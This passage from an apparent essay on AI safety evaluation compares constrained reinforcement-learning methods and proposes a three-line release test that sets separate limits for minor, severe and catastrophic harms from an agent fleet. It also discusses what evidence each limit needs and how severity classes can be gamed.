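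A hard budget suits moderate harms that build up during a task and the system can measure immediately, such as money an agent spends by mistake. It is a poor way to limit annual harm. If each of A's 10 million tasks a year had a budget of one unit, A could do 10 million units of harm without breaking the rule. The method also doesn't prevent overruns during training.

Outright bans are more reliable when the developer knows which actions are dangerous. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026), a paper on mobile networks, software switches off a base station when its remaining energy budget can't cover another step. This rule is off during training so that the system can learn from its violations. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be payment software that rejects any transfer the agent requests above a certain amount. Such bans suit catastrophic harms, but they can't prevent a catastrophe that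 results from permitted actions.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) ranks objectives instead of setting limits. Its algorithms look for the safest policies first, then choose the one with the highest reward. A small tolerance lets them also consider policies that are almost as safe. Ranking is useful when nobody knows how safe the system can be, since a numerical limit might be impossible to meet or needlessly loose.

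Ranking could therefore suit catastrophic harms, but the outcome depends heavily on the tolerance. With no tolerance, a policy with a catastrophe rate of 0.0010 a year ranks above one with a rate of 0.0011, even if the safer policy completes almost no tasks. In one of Skalse and colleagues' tests, the safest algorithm earned no reward at all. In another, every method drove a car through a busy junction with about as many collisions as a car acting at random, yet learned to earn more reward. The researchers describe their algorithms as failing gracefully, but the developer of a real car would want training to stop.

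For minor harms, the most useful addition is a statistical safety margin. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a language model under a deliberately pessimistic cost limit, then test it on m prompts they have held back. They release the model only if

average cost + t × s/√m ≤ limit

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t depends on the confidence level. Otherwise the method returns "No Solution Found". In 30 trials at 90% confidence, it never returned an unsafe model. Thirty clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, however, and every candidate passed, so the trials didn't test whether the method would reject a bad one.

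The formula assumes that the average harm per task in the test roughly follows a normal curve, an assumption that is badly wrong when catastrophes are rare. In 4,000 of A's tasks, a tester would typically record four minor harms and no catastrophe. The upper bound would then be about 0.0016 units per task, below A's true average of 0.002. The researchers mention an alternative bound that requires only a maximum harm per task, but with a maximum of a million units, the bound would be about 17,000 units per task, too high for any system to pass.

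Developers may also be able to use different kinds of limit for different classes of harm. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) extends its theory to combinations such as an average limit on one cost and a CVaR limit on another. Its grid-world and highway experiments used one limit at a time, so it is unclear how well a system would train under such combinations.

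### A three-line release test

A developer can apply the same limits before release, whatever the training method. Suppose a company requires the following, per year of 10 million tasks:

| Limit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 12,000 minor harms | 10,000 | 20,000 (fails) | 10,000 |
| At most 0.02 events of 100,000 to 500,000 units | 0 | 0 | 0.05 (fails) |
| At most 0.001 events above 500,000 units | 0.01 (fails) | 0 | 0 |

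Each system fails a different line, although all three meet the budget of 20,000 units. Halving A's minor harms would not help it pass.

A company that also wants to limit total harm should keep the old budget as a fourth line, because a system at every limit, with events of 500,000 units in the second class and a million in the third, would have an expected harm of 23,000 units. None of the three systems causes harms between a few units and 100,000, but a real test would need at least one more line for them.

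Each line needs its own kind of evidence:

| Line | What to count | Exposure | Main evidence | Uncertainty to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Each individual harm | Tasks | A large random sample of realistic tasks | 95% range, and the share of harms that reviewers miss |
| Severe | Events, with all harm from one cause added up | Tasks, and uses of risky functions | Tests of each step in a known path to harm | A range for each step, and any untested paths |
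| Catastrophic | Events, added up across every copy | A year of the whole fleet's use | Technical limits on what the system can do | A range of estimates, and the assumption that matters most |

The first limit is one harm in 833 tasks, or about 12,000 a year, which is frequent enough for a test to check directly. If A caused 100 minor harms in 100,000 test tasks, the 95% range for its yearly harms would be about 8,100 to 12,200, which is slightly too wide to show that A passes. With 1,000 harms in a million tasks, the range would narrow to about 9,400 to 10,600, and A would pass. But if those harms came in batches of 100 from shared faults, the range would be ten times as wide and the result would again be inconclusive.

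A shared fault that cancels a million bookings should count as a million minor harms on the first line and as one catastrophe on the third. Counting it twice is harmless because nobody adds the lines together.

The second limit is one event in 500 million tasks, which is too rare for ordinary testing. Suppose C's severe events happen when the agent makes a mistaken bulk change and a human reviewer misses it. If C makes ten such changes a year and the reviewer misses one in 200, the rate is

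10 × 1/200 = 0.05 a year

A stricter review that missed only one in 500 would bring the rate down to 0.02. About 1,500 staged changes without a miss would support that miss rate at 95% confidence. The developer should also report that ten mistaken changes in a year are consistent with a true rate of about 18 a year, in which case the system would still fail. C might also cause severe harm in some other way nobody tested.

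For the third line, the best evidence is a limit on the damage a system can do. Suppose the booking company's servers accept at most 1,000 changes an hour from all copies of the agent combined, unless a person approves more. A single fault could then cancel at most 24,000 bookings a day, so it would have to go unnoticed for about three weeks to cancel 500,000. The developer would mainly have to show that staff would notice the fault sooner and that the agent couldn't bypass the cap.

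The limit on catastrophes should apply to all copies in the fleet combined. If each of ten copies were allowed 0.001 catastrophes a year, the company could cause one every hundred years on average, as A does now.

The test should have three possible results: pass, fail and not established. If experts put a system's catastrophe rate between 0.0001 and 0.01 a year, they haven't shown that it meets a limit of 0.001. "Not established" will be a common result on the third line, and a company under commercial pressure may be tempted to treat it as a pass.

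### Objections to severity classes

The boundaries between classes are partly arbitrary, and moving one can change whether a system passes. If the third class covered events above 1,000,000 units instead of 500,000, A's catastrophe of exactly 1,000,000 units would fall in the second class. The catastrophe's rate of 0.01 is below that class's limit, so A would pass the whole test.

The single budget is arbitrary too, because somebody has to choose the 20,000 and the exchange rate between harms. Severity classes at least make those choices visible. A developer can also move each boundary by a factor of two and report whether the result changes, or use more classes so that the permitted rate falls in smaller steps. That makes the boundaries less important, but it doesn't justify accepting one catastrophe per thousand years and not two. No calculation can settle that figure, and the people affected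 by the system should have a say in it.

Developers could also split or reclassify events to pass. Suppose a system causes events of 600,000 units at a rate of 0.003 a year, three times the limit on the third line. If the developer recorded each one as six events of 100,000 units, the rate on the second line would be 0.018 a year and the system would pass.

The best safeguard is to write the counting rules before the test, add up all harm with the same cause, and have someone outside the company classify the incidents. This works well for a faulty update with a known date, but less well for a subtle flaw whose errors are scattered over many months. If only the developer can see the logs, outsiders may not know there is anything to dispute.

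With more limits, there may also be no useful policy that satisfies them all. Roy and colleagues' character could complete its task under any one of five restrictions. Under all five at once, it obeyed them but stopped making progress. The researchers then added a sixth requirement, that the character reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and the character learned to meet all six.

In another test, the researchers required the character never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The multiplier kept growing until performance collapsed. The researchers fixed this by rescaling the multipliers so that they couldn't grow indefinitely. Rescaling keeps training stable, but it can't make an impossible limit achievable, so a developer still has to check the final policy against every limit.

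If no policy can meet the limits, the sensible conclusion is that the system isn't ready for that use or needs fewer powers. But training may also fail because the algorithm didn't find an acceptable policy that exists. The earlier attempts to train robots under tighter limits show how difficult it can be to tell which has happened, and there is no general test for complex systems. A developer who loosens a limit after a failed training run may be giving up safety that a better algorithm could have provided.

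The most serious objection is that a class with no recorded events provides no training signal. If A's training run contains no catastrophe, the measured rate is zero, which is below the limit of 0.001. The multiplier λ₃ therefore stays at zero, and the third limit has no effect on training.

When the developer knows how a catastrophe could happen, an earlier step can stand in for it. In the earlier example, one skipped confirmation in 10,000 sets off A's catastrophe. A limit of 0.001 catastrophes a year therefore allows ten skipped confirmations a year:

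0.001 / 0.0001 = 10

A skips about 100 confirmations a year, so a training run of 10 million tasks would contain enough skipped confirmations to raise the multiplier. The developer could also simulate catastrophes, or enforce the confirmation in software so that the agent can't skip it.

None of these measures helps train the system to avoid a failure whose cause nobody has thought of. A cap on booking changes might still limit the damage, but only if the failure involves bookings.
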